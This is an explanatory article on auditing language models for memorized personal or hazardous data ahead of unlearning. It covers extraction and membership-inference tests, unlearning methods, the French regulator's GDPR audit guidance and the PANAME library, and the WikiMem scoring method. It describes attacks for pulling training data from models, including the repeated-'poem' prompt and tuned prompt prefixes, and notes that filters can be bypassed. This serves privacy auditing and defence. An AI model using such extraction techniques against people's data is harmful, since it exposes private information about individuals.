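# Auditing large language models to find sensitive content that must be unlearned

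## What an audit looks for, and why unlearning needs its result

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its billions of numerical parameters to fit a huge collection of text, much of it scraped from the web. Some of that text contains material that somebody later wants removed from the model, such as a private person's address, the lyrics of a song, or knowledge that would help in building a weapon. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned such material, without training it again from scratch.

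Every unlearning method needs a target, which an audit tries to find. The auditor questions or inspects a trained model to find out which personal or hazardous knowledge it holds and how easily a user could extract it.

### From the web into the parameters

No human reads the training data before a model learns from it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audits CommonPool, a scraped dataset of 12.8 billion samples, for personal information. The auditors worked on 0.1% of it, which was still too much to check sample by sample, and estimated the rest.

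Automatic detectors can search more text, but their counts differ widely. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports 38 million phone numbers in the Pile, an open collection of training text including web pages, research papers and patents, and estimates that 65% are genuine. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked a sample of the same detector's phone numbers by hand and found that almost none were real. Many kinds of ten-digit strings look like American phone numbers. For example, 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type, begins with a Dallas area code. Using stricter rules, they estimate about 280,000 phone numbers in the usual US and Canadian format, along with 12.6 million email addresses and 4.4 million IP addresses.

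Hazardous knowledge comes from the same sources, in scientific papers or discussions of software flaws. It is harder to spot than an email address because it has no fixed format, and a passage that is harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with others.

Removing information from a search engine is simpler than removing it from a language model. A search engine keeps an index that maps words to documents, so its operator can change an entry to stop a page from appearing in searches for a person's name. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice gave people the right to ask for this. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that Google now receives about 47,000 such requests a month. Each request lists the web addresses to be de-listed. Training a language model spreads what it takes from a document over many parameters, which also serve other purposes and aren't labelled with their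 sources. Even where the law requires erasure, there is therefore no entry that a person can identify or a developer can delete.

### Memorization and extraction

Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce particular training text or facts. Extraction means getting the model to output memorized content by prompting it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which concerns its outputs. A model can have memorized text that no known prompt extracts.

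The strictest test is for verbatim memorization. The auditor gives the model the text that came just before an item in the training data and checks whether the model continues with exactly that item. Subramani and colleagues ran this test on 483 pieces of personal information they had verified by hand, giving each model up to 80 tokens of preceding text. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of them character for character. The smallest model they tested, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

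Approximate memorization allows small differences from the original text. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) counts a sequence as memorized if its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the original, is at least 0.75. About three times as many sequences qualify under this rule as under exact matching, so a reported memorization rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

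Memorization can also be associative, meaning that the model supplies a fact when the prompt contains only related information, such as the person's name. Such prompts are closer to what a curious stranger would type. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both verbatim and associative memorization in 32 languages, on models with public training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of email addresses when given the text that preceded them, and about 0.06% when given prompts built around the person's name.

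Luo and colleagues also doubt that most of these successes were memorization. Many addresses follow the pattern firstname.lastname@company, so a model can assemble one from a name even if it never saw the address. To test this, they measured how much of each target already appeared in the prompt. Overlap averaged 0.90 where the model succeeded and 0.50 where it failed, and when they kept only prompts with little overlap, recovery fell almost to zero. Many of the phone numbers the model recovered followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

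Subramani and colleagues did not control for such cues, so their 13.6% probably includes some reconstruction, though it is hard to say how much. Pythia-6.9B also returned 14% of IP addresses exactly. A person's name does not help in guessing an IP address, but a neighbouring address in the same document might have helped. The distinction between recall and reconstruction matters for unlearning because a developer cannot delete an email address that the model constructs from a naming convention.

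Longer texts raise the same doubt, since a good model will sometimes guess the end of a sentence it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) proposes running every test twice, on training text and on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, correctly finished 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data when the missing part was ten tokens long. On unseen passages its rate was roughly a quarter of that, so about a quarter of its successes on training text reflect predictability rather than memorization. Researchers usually guard against lucky guesses by requiring a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, as evidence of memorization.

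That rule does not work for a birthplace or a phone number, because these are far too short. Cooper and colleagues also point out that an auditor's failure to extract a text is no evidence that the model never trained on it, since another prompt might succeed.

### Scoring a single fact

For short facts, then, auditors compare the true answer with false ones, usually by their negative log-likelihood (NLL). The model assigns each token in a text a probability based on the tokens before it, and the NLL is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower NLL means that the model assigns the text a higher probability.

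Take the sentence "Ana teaches physics", and suppose that each word is one token. The model gives "Ana" a probability of 0.01 as an opening, "teaches" 0.05 after "Ana", and "physics" 0.2 after "Ana teaches". With natural logarithms:

NLL = −ln 0.01 − ln 0.05 − ln 0.2 = 4.61 + 3.00 + 1.61 ≈ 9.21

The model assigns "chemistry" a probability of only 0.02. Replacing "physics" with "chemistry" leaves the first two terms unchanged but raises the last to 3.91 and the total to 11.51. This total is 2.30 higher than the one for "physics", so the model assigns the "physics" version ten times the probability.

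A sentence like this, which states a possible fact about a person, is a probe sentence. Staufer calls it a canary, but other researchers reserve that word for an artificial string planted in training data to measure how much the model memorizes. "Chemistry" is a counterfactual value, meaning a false but plausible answer. One comparison proves little, because the model might assign physics a higher probability than chemistry after any name. A serious test needs many counterfactual values and a correction for the probability the model assigns to each value regardless of the name.

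### Traits that the model works out

Some privacy leaks don't depend on the model having memorized anything about the person. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, income and location. One commenter mentioned waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Across eight traits, the best model's first guesses were right about 85% of the time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) cites a later system of four cooperating agents that reached 85 to 92% on pseudonymous accounts.

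When a model infers where someone lives from text in its prompt, unlearning has no stored record to remove. For example, it may infer that a person lives in Melbourne because they mention hook turns. Removing the association between hook turns and Melbourne would damage ordinary knowledge and protect hardly anyone. An auditor who finds that a model can state where someone lives therefore has to establish whether the answer came from training or from clues in the prompt, because only answers that came from training belong on a removal list.

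### Can an auditor tell what was in the training data?

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Most methods are based on the idea that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. They compute a score for each text, often the negative log-likelihood (NLL) with some adjustment, and classify the text as a member of the training data if its score is beyond a chosen threshold.

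Researchers usually report success as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. Older papers reported values around 0.8, but many of them used old texts as members and recent ones as non-members. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a finding that a classifier can also score well on such tests without using the model, by telling old text from new.

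Scores drop when that flaw is removed. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. They then tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some methods changed by as much as 0.42.

Membership inference remains unreliable even with much more computing power. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models to learn how each text's score changes when the text is in the training data. Under realistic training conditions, their AUC stayed below 0.7. They also found no correlation between the texts this attack identified and those they could extract. Luo and colleagues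 got results close to chance on passages containing email addresses. Membership inference can still provide some information about large collections, but an AUC of 0.68 is too low to tell one person whether a model trained on a particular page about them.

### What an unlearning method does with a list

Unlearning methods take two sets of examples as input. The forget set contains the examples to remove, and the retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The retain set guards against collateral damage, which is the unintended loss of other knowledge or abilities.

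The cleanest unlearning method is to retrain the model without the forget set. This is exact by definition but usually too expensive for a large model. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer who plans ahead can split the data among several smaller models and retrain only those that saw the unwanted records. All other methods only approximate the result of retraining.

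Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by shifting the model's parameters to make the text in the forget set less probable instead of more. Used alone, it can wreck the model, so a common variant, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the balance between the two as a single weight, where 0 is pure ascent, 1 is pure training on the retain set and 0.5 is the standard mixture.

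Some unlearning methods use preference-based losses, which developers also use to make chatbots polite. In direct preference optimization for unlearning, the developer supplies pairs of answers, an invented one to prefer and the true one to avoid. Negative preference optimization uses only the true answer and penalizes it relative to its probability in the original model. The penalty weakens as the true answer becomes less likely, which makes the method gentler than plain gradient ascent.

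In representation editing, the developer looks for the layers, neurons or internal activations that contribute to recalling a fact and alters them. Success depends on finding the right ones, which is itself an audit problem.

Filters block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user, without changing the model's parameters. They are the only option for somebody who runs a service on another company's model. But the knowledge remains in the model, and anyone who gets around the filter can access it.

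There is some dispute about how many of these methods count as unlearning. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) classes gradient ascent and negative preference optimization as output suppression, because they mainly change what the model is likely to say under particular prompts. Chen and colleagues' results support this view, since they could still recover supposedly forgotten answers from models treated with these methods.

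### TOFU, the standard exercise

Researchers often compare unlearning methods on *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. The experimenter trains a model on all the pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%) and remember the rest. Because the authors are fictitious, the model can only have learned about them from this training. The experimenter can also train a second model on only the authors to be kept, and use it as the ideal result for comparison.

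Maini and colleagues score both utility and forgetting. They measure utility with questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts, which shows how far any damage spreads. They measure forgetting with a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a reworded true answer, with each probability adjusted for length. If the false answers average 0.1 and the true one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, so the model still gives the true answer a clearly higher probability. A statistical test then compares these ratios with those of the model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten. None of the four methods in the original paper achieved effective forgetting.

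TOFU made unlearning measurable, but it supplies the forget set, so it leaves out the search for the content to remove. Maini and colleagues themselves call it "far from trivial" to work out what a model trained on trillions of tokens should forget.

### From audit to removal and back

Outside the benchmark, removal is one step in a cycle, and different people can carry out different steps. What they can do depends largely on their access to the model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as access only to a model's outputs. White-box access adds the parameters and internal activations. Shi and colleagues use "grey-box" for the case in between, where the auditor gets outputs and token probabilities and can therefore compute an NLL. Even an auditor with white-box access may not have the training data, because many developers publish a model's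 parameters but not its corpus.

| Step | What happens | What it takes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Search the model for personal or hazardous knowledge | Outputs for questioning; probabilities for NLL; parameters or training data for deeper searches | Any user for questioning; the developer for everything; outsiders for more if the model is open |
| Triage | Decide which findings justify removal | The findings and a legal or safety standard | Developer, regulator or court, often after a request |
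| Forget set | Turn each finding into example texts | The findings, and preferably the training data | Mostly the developer |
| Removal | Run the unlearning method | Parameters, except for filters | The developer, or anyone holding an open model |
| Re-audit | Check that the target is gone and that nothing else has become extractable | At least the access of the first audit, and ideally the old model | Developer or outside auditor |

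Triage requires judgment, though it is easy to overlook because it involves no computation. Staufer cites search engine approval rates of 3 to 34% for de-listing requests about matters such as a person's political or professional life, and 48 to 97% for more sensitive matters such as home addresses or ethnicity. Similarly, an audit may find that a model correctly reports a senator's voting record, but few people would put that information in a forget set.

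Also, the people with the strongest reason to look for a private fact can usually only type questions to the model, while the developer can search everything but does not know whose facts to look for.

Research has concentrated on removal. Staufer observes that unlearning methods assume a precisely defined forget set and do not identify which personal data a model has memorized. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about copyright. A songwriter can ask a developer to stop a model from reproducing a song, but the algorithm needs particular passages as input, and the request does not contain them.

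## What the French data protection authority asks developers to test

The most concrete official instructions for auditing a model come from France's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL). Its guidance explains how developers should find out whether a model can reveal the people in its training data. The guidance applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on what organisations may do with information about identifiable people.

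Under the GDPR, people can require any organisation that processes their personal data to give them a copy of it (Article 15), correct mistakes in it (Article 16) and, in certain cases, erase it (Article 17). These rights clearly apply to a training dataset, but they apply to the trained model only if the model itself contains personal data.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, declined to treat all models trained on personal data as anonymous (Opinion 28/2024; EDPB, 2024). Such a model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether deliberately or by accident. Both assessments must take into account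 all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities judge each case separately.

Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL gives a percentage for "insignificant" or says how close a match must be to count, and strict and lenient matching rules can produce very different totals. Even a low rate can affect many people. At the 0.06% rate that Luo and colleagues measured for prompts built around a name, a model would reveal about 7,600 of the Pile's estimated 12.6 million email addresses. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different datasets, but a regulator would have to decide whether a number like that is insignificant.

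### From warning signs to attacks

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the EDPB's test into a procedure. Every provider that trains a model on personal data has to analyse whether the GDPR covers the model. A provider that concludes it does not must be able to show the CNIL its reasons. Its file should include any impact assessment, the advice of its data protection officer, the measures it took during training to limit memorization and, in most cases, the results of attacks on the finished model.

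The provider first looks for signs that the model is likely to have memorized people's data. In the dataset, these include full names and exact birth dates, unusual records, and repeated copies of the same text. A model is also more likely to memorize if it has many parameters for the amount of data, or if its developer fine-tuned it (trained it further for a special purpose) on personal data. The provider then checks whether training used differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record. Finally, the provider considers whether the model generates text like its training data and whether researchers have successfully attacked similar models.

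According to the CNIL, a single warning sign can be reason enough to run attack tests on a model. Its example is a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. Few patients come from certain areas, so their records stand out, and an attacker might learn from the model's scores whether one of them has the disease. The CNIL sees the same need for tests on a large language model trained on unmodified web text, so a developer of a general chatbot can hardly avoid testing. Neither the absence of warning signs nor a few quick prompts that fail to produce training data prove that a model reveals no personal data.

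Next, the provider works out which attacks are realistic, considering their cost, the time they take, the technology available and any extra information an attacker could get. It must include attacks by people without authorized access, since someone might steal the model. Restricting access makes extraction less likely but does not automatically make the model anonymous. A model that a few employees use may need less testing than one open to the public, which implies that a company should redo the analysis before publishing an internal model's parameters.

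The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. The attacks it lists include attempts to make the model reproduce training text, membership inference, and reconstruction of training records from the model's behaviour. Once an attack succeeds, the provider notes the type of data extracted and decides whether to continue. In one of the CNIL's examples, a hospital fine-tunes a language model trained on public text, using pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital can stop there, but then it must assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract. If it continues with harder attacks, it may be able to show that the reports are better protected, which affects the safeguards it needs.

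Stopping early saves money and may be enough to determine whether the GDPR applies. It is a poor basis for unlearning, though, because the hospital would know that its model leaks but not which patients or passages to put in a forget set.

Some of the listed attacks also provide weak evidence when applied to language models. Membership inference is so unreliable that a model that withstands it may still have memorized a great deal of its training data. The CNIL warns that resistance to one technique is no evidence of resistance to another.

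A provider whose model fails the test can still build a protective system around it. The system might block users' access to the parameters, limit who can log in, filter outputs and record suspicious activity. The CNIL always requires the provider to then test the whole system by attacking it. If extracting personal data has become sufficiently unlikely, use of the system can fall outside the GDPR even though the model itself remains subject to it.

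### How often to test

The CNIL recommends that providers "regularly" check whether their analysis still holds, taking into account new extraction techniques, but no rule sets how often.

A model that passed earlier tests can still fail against a new attack. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, recalls that users could once make ChatGPT release training data by having it repeat the word "poem". A provider that had tested only sensible questions would have missed this. The publication of a new attack or further training on personal data is therefore probably a better reason to test again than a fixed schedule.

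If someone extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider must consider whether this is a data breach. It must notify the CNIL within 72 hours if the breach is likely to put people at risk, and inform the people themselves if the risk is high. The CNIL can require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model. However, a provider that tested thoroughly, kept proper records and reacted correctly may escape liability if the attack was unforeseeable.

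### PANAME, a shared set of attacks

Many companies would struggle to run these tests because the methods are scattered across academic papers and the accompanying code usually needs a lot of work before a business can use it. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced the Privacy Auditing of AI Models project, an 18-month effort to build a common software library. The CNIL runs the project and supplies the legal framework. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms, is in charge of writing the software. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, and iPoP, a privacy research project led by the computer science institute Inria, provides the scientific direction.

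In March 2026 the partners were looking for unpaid volunteers in the EU to test the library on their own models. The CNIL's call for testers, *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), explains three families of attack.

In membership inference, an attacker looks for unusually confident outputs. If a medical model gives one patient's record a score close to 100% when its scores are usually lower, that record may have been in its training data. The attacker can check by training substitute models with and without certain records, as Hayes and colleagues did with their reference models. The call asked volunteers whether they could supply such "shadow models", which is a lot to ask for a large language model.

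In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and tries out values for the rest. Suppose she knows a man's age, sex and postcode and wants his income. She enters €20,000 and then €80,000, and the model responds with much more confidence to the second. This resembles the comparison between "physics" and "chemistry" in the previous section, and it needs the same kind of control, because the model may only have learned that people in that postcode have high incomes. The CNIL says that the attack should reveal something about the individual beyond such general patterns, but its worked example includes no step to check whether it does.

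The third family of attacks reconstructs training data from models that do not generate data, such as face recognition systems. The attacker starts with an image of random pixels and has the model score how likely the image is to show a certain person. She then changes the image step by step to raise that score, until a blurred but recognisable face appears. This is less relevant to chatbots, since users can ask them for text directly.

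The tests can count as processing of personal data, because a successful attack produces the information that the auditor wants to protect. The CNIL therefore told volunteers to work in a secure environment, restrict access to the results and keep a record of what they did. It also told them not to base any decision about an individual on the results.

The partners released the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, after trials with about thirty companies. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*, it covers every stage of an audit: connecting to the model, preparing a dataset, running the attacks, measuring the risk and writing a report. It supports black-box and white-box tests. An auditor can connect it to a commercial chatbot through an OpenAI-style API, or load an open model saved in GGUF, a common file format for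 running models on a personal computer. The partners plan a scientific challenge and, in early 2027, a practical workshop.

They also caution that a negative result cannot rule out leaks. One reason is that membership inference needs a candidate text and attribute inference needs a partly known record. These attacks can confirm a suspicion about material the auditor already has, but they won't find a person nobody thought to look for.

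### When one person asks

A PANAME report might show that a developer's model leaks email addresses, but a person who writes to the developer wants to know about her own address. The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) covers such requests and recommends telling people whether the answer concerns the training data, the model or both.

If the developer still has the training data, it can look for the person there first and then test whether the model reproduces what it found. The search may be difficult because there is often too much scraped text to search by keyword. The CNIL suggests that developers index the addresses of the pages they scraped and ask the person which pages mention her, though the GDPR does not oblige them to keep every address. A developer that has deleted its training data can use what it still knows about the sources to guess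 what kinds of information the model may have memorized.

For generative models, the CNIL recommends an internal procedure for querying the model, for example with a list of carefully chosen prompts. The developer may also ask the person for prompts that she thinks reveal her data. She could give the model the beginning of a page about herself and see whether it completes the rest. It helps that she knows the true answers, but she sees only the model's outputs and will rarely know which pages about her the developer scraped. A developer that relies on her prompts alone will therefore miss data that its own staff could find by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to text.

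A correct answer may also mislead her, because the model might have inferred it from general patterns or the chatbot might have just looked it up on the web. If the chatbot looked it up, the information is not in the model, and she may have to send her request to whoever runs the search component.

What the developer must tell a person about her data depends on what it finds. If it confirms that the model has memorized her data, it must tell her so and, if she wants a copy, show her examples of the outputs. Often the developer will find her data in the training set but fail to extract any of it from the model. The CNIL then recommends telling her that the developer used her data for training and that the model may have memorized it. If the developer no longer has the training data and cannot rule out memorization, it should tell her that too. This is unsatisfying for her, but failing to extract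 data does not prove that the model hasn't memorized it.

According to the CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), when someone asks for their data to be erased, a developer that still has the training data should by default remove that person's data and retrain the model. It can handle several requests together. The GDPR normally allows one month to respond, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous. After retraining, the developer must provide the new version to its users and, where necessary, require them by contract to stop using the old one.

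Few developers could afford to retrain a large model every three months, and the CNIL accepts cost as a reason to refuse a request. It weighs the expense against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do. For example, a developer may in principle refuse to remove a public figure from a model that correctly describes that person's public offices. But if a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, the developer must in principle offer a solution.

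When retraining is disproportionate, the CNIL recommends filtering the outputs, while acknowledging that a filter deletes nothing from the model. It prefers general rules that detect and mask personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist is sensitive, and people can sometimes infer who is on it. If a chatbot answers questions about everyone in a village except one woman, users can guess that she objected.

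The CNIL does not include unlearning among the two main techniques it recognises, though it describes the field as promising. It says that developers generally cannot identify everything a model has memorised about a person without that person's help. It also warns that developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse if unlearning and extraction techniques improve. Cheap and reliable unlearning would therefore remove the strongest ground for refusal, the cost of retraining.

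### False statements about real people

Some people complain because a model has invented something about them. The privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in Austria in April 2024, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it, which would also have blocked other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint, in Norway, on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number of children. These are noyb's accounts and its reading of the law, and neither complaint establishes what the GDPR requires.

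The CNIL treats false statements about people as a reason to take a request seriously, for example when a model falsely attributes a crime to someone or presents a living person as dead. The only remedies it offers are retraining and filters. Retraining may not help with these errors, because if the model invented the claim, there may be no page for the developer to delete from the training data.

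An audit of this kind of harm therefore gives the developer a false output, which it could use as a forget set, but no training text that explains it. The developer would also have to check that the model doesn't replace one invented crime with another, and that it still gives correct information about the man's town.

### Does a model contain personal data at all?

Some regulators and scholars reject the premise of this guidance. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data. During training, the model breaks text into tokens and keeps only numerical relations between them. No token or number in the model identifies anyone by itself, and nobody can look up a person in the model as they could in a database. On this view, the rights of access and erasure apply to what users type into a chatbot and what it answers,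 but not to the model itself. Some writers in law and economics argue similarly.

The Hamburg authority also pointed out that a correct output doesn't prove memorization, because a model can produce a true statement by chance or from general patterns. Luo and colleagues' results for email addresses support this.

The EDPB's test is whether someone can extract the data by realistic means, so the form of storage is largely irrelevant. In its call for testers, the CNIL compares a trained model to a compression system. Like a model, a compressed file contains no readable names, yet anyone with the right program can restore them. The comparison is imperfect, since a compressed file gives back everything and a model only a small part. Still, Pythia-6.9B reproduced IP addresses for Subramani and colleagues, which guessing from a name cannot explain. The Hamburg position is hard to defend for data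 that a model returns reliably and could not have worked out. It is more plausible for the many people who appear once in a huge corpus and about whom no attack has recovered anything.

The choice between the two views matters especially for open models. If only outputs count, a company that filters its chatbot has done all it needs to. But once it publishes the parameters, anyone can run the model without the filter, and a person who wants her address removed would have to ask each operator separately. Under the CNIL's approach, she can also ask the company that trained the model.

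A change to the GDPR's definition of personal data could shift this boundary. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if somebody else does. Under this wording, a developer could argue that its model is anonymous in its own hands because it cannot tell whose data the parameters reflect. The EDPB's test is broader because it also counts what other people could do with the model. The CNIL has kept to that broader test. According to Data Governance Signal, it again linked PANAME to the EDPB's opinion when it released the tool in December 2026.

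## WikiMem: measuring what open models associate with a named person

Most privacy audits measure how much a model leaks in total, for example the share of email addresses it can reproduce. Someone who asks a developer what a model has learned about her needs a test built around her name. Staufer (2025) created WikiMem for this purpose, combining a large set of probe sentences about people with a score that compares the true ending of each sentence with false ones.

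### An earlier tool for testing one's own data

*ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lets people check whether a model leaks their details. A user enters several facts about herself, and the tool builds prompts that contain all but one of them. For example, a prompt might give her name and email address and stop where her phone number would go.

Kim and colleagues tried this on OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using the contact details of 10,000 people from the Pile, part of its training data. With five handwritten prompt templates, the model produced the exact phone number in 0.0047% of cases. A developer can extract more because it has access to the model's parameters. To test this, they used the details of 128 other people to train a short series of numerical vectors that goes in front of the prompt. This raised the rate to 1.3%, far above what the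 handwritten prompts had achieved.

ProPILE handles five kinds of information: phone numbers, email addresses, postal addresses, family relationships and universities. WikiMem covers 243, and it can detect an association even if the model never generates the answer.

### From facts to probe sentences

Staufer writes each personal fact as a triple (h, p, v) of human, property and value, such as (Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). The properties come from Wikidata, a public database of facts maintained by volunteers. Wikidata has 5,824 properties related to people, according to *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026). WikiMem keeps those that fit into a sentence and have values for at least 100 people. They include occupation and spouse, but also blood type and criminal convictions.

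Each test starts from a base sentence such as "Jane's profession is biologist". Because small changes in wording can change a model's response, Staufer had one language model write 50 paraphrases of each base sentence and another rank them for accuracy and variety. Staufer kept the ten best, which gives eleven wordings per fact including the base sentence. The false answers are 100 values of the same property, taken from randomly chosen people in Wikidata, so an occupation is compared with other occupations.

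### How the score works

The score measures how much a person's name lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a value, beyond what a similar name would do:

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

Here h is the real name, h₀ is a generic subject such as "this person", and h̃ is a scrambled version of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" or "Jane Eod" for Jane Doe. The average is over all the scrambled versions. Staufer sets the weight α to 1.

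The first bracket is the drop in NLL when the real name replaces the generic subject. Using this difference removes the advantage of values that have a high probability for anybody. The second part subtracts the drop that similar-looking names produce, because a model may assign a high probability to someone with a Korean-looking name speaking Korean without having learned anything about that person.

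Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model associates Mirela Dosk, an invented person, with her true occupation, beekeeper. The example uses only four counterfactual values to keep it short. The NLLs in the table cover only the occupation, because the opening words add the same amount to every row of a column and so cannot change the ranking.

| Occupation | NLL, generic person | NLL, Mirela Dosk | NLL, similar names (average) | Drop for her name | Drop for similar names | Score |
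|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Violinist | 7.5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Beekeeper (true) | 9.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Nurse | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Footballer | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Without any correction, "teacher" ranks first because it has the lowest NLL for her name. But the model also assigns it a high probability for a generic person, so the first correction leaves it with a score of only 0.2. "Violinist" then ranks first with 4.2, because this model associates names like hers with violinists. The scrambled names lower its NLL almost as much, so the second correction removes most of that score. "Beekeeper" then ranks first with 3.5, since only her actual name makes it much more likely.

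When α is 1, the generic subject has no effect on the final score because the formula adds NLL(h₀, v) once and subtracts it once. This leaves the average NLL for the similar names minus the NLL for the real one, which for "beekeeper" is 8.5 − 5.0 = 3.5. The published results therefore depend entirely on how well the scrambled names resemble the real one. "Enaj" doesn't look like an English woman's name, so the correction probably misses some of what a model can guess from "Jane".

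### Rank, lead margin and strength

For a given wording, Staufer counts a fact as memorized if the true value scores highest among all candidates. If a person has several true values, such as two occupations, only one of them needs to rank first. Near-synonyms such as "English" and "British English" count as the same answer.

The lead margin is the winner's score minus the best counterfactual score. For Mirela Dosk it is 3.5 − 0.3 = 3.2. To calculate the strength, the auditor also works out a margin for every other candidate by subtracting the best competing score from its own. These margins are −3.4 for "teacher", −3.2 for "violinist", −3.7 for "nurse" and −3.8 for "footballer". The mean of all five is −2.18 and their standard deviation is 2.70, so:

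z* = (3.2 − (−2.18)) / 2.70 ≈ 1.99

The strength measures how far the top-ranked candidate stands out from the others, but a strength of 3 is not strong evidence of memorization by itself. If 101 scores were random draws from a bell curve, the top-ranked candidate would have a strength of about 2.8 on average.

A detail can also win even if the model would rarely give it as an answer. An NLL of 5.0 is a probability of about 0.7%, while "teacher" has about 6%, so a user who asked for Mirela Dosk's occupation would get "teacher" much more often. Kim and colleagues estimate the number of queries needed to extract a detail as the inverse of its probability, which is about 150 here. WikiMem can find memorization that ordinary questions would rarely reveal, but an auditor who wants to know how easily a detail can be extracted also has to look at the uncorrected probabilities.

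### What the models associated with 200 people

Staufer tested 15 models, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on 200 people from Wikidata. Half of the people had high web presence and half had low, judged by their Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. The tests covered occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Staufer compressed the models to four bits per parameter, which made almost no difference to the results. Compressing them to one or two bits sharply reduced the scores.

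The rates below are the percentage of probe sentences in which a true value ranked above every counterfactual, for nine of the models. Random ranking would give about 1%, or slightly more for people with several true values.

| Model | Rate, well-known people | Rate, lesser-known people | Strength, well-known | Strength, lesser-known | Lesser-known people with no memorized property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
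| Pythia-410M | 10.2% | 4.4% | 2.73 | 2.51 | 31 of 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 26.3% | 11.7% | 3.09 | 2.92 | 7 of 100 |
| Pythia-12B | 24.2% | 9.5% | 3.11 | 2.97 | 17 of 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.1% | 11.7% | 3.09 | 3.03 | 12 of 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.4% | 18.3% | 3.72 | 3.07 | 9 of 100 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3 of 100 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | 38.3% | 18.7% | 3.77 | 3.37 | 5 of 100 |
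| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 29.0% | 13.5% | 3.16 | 2.66 | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 2.55 | 2.27 | 46 of 100 |

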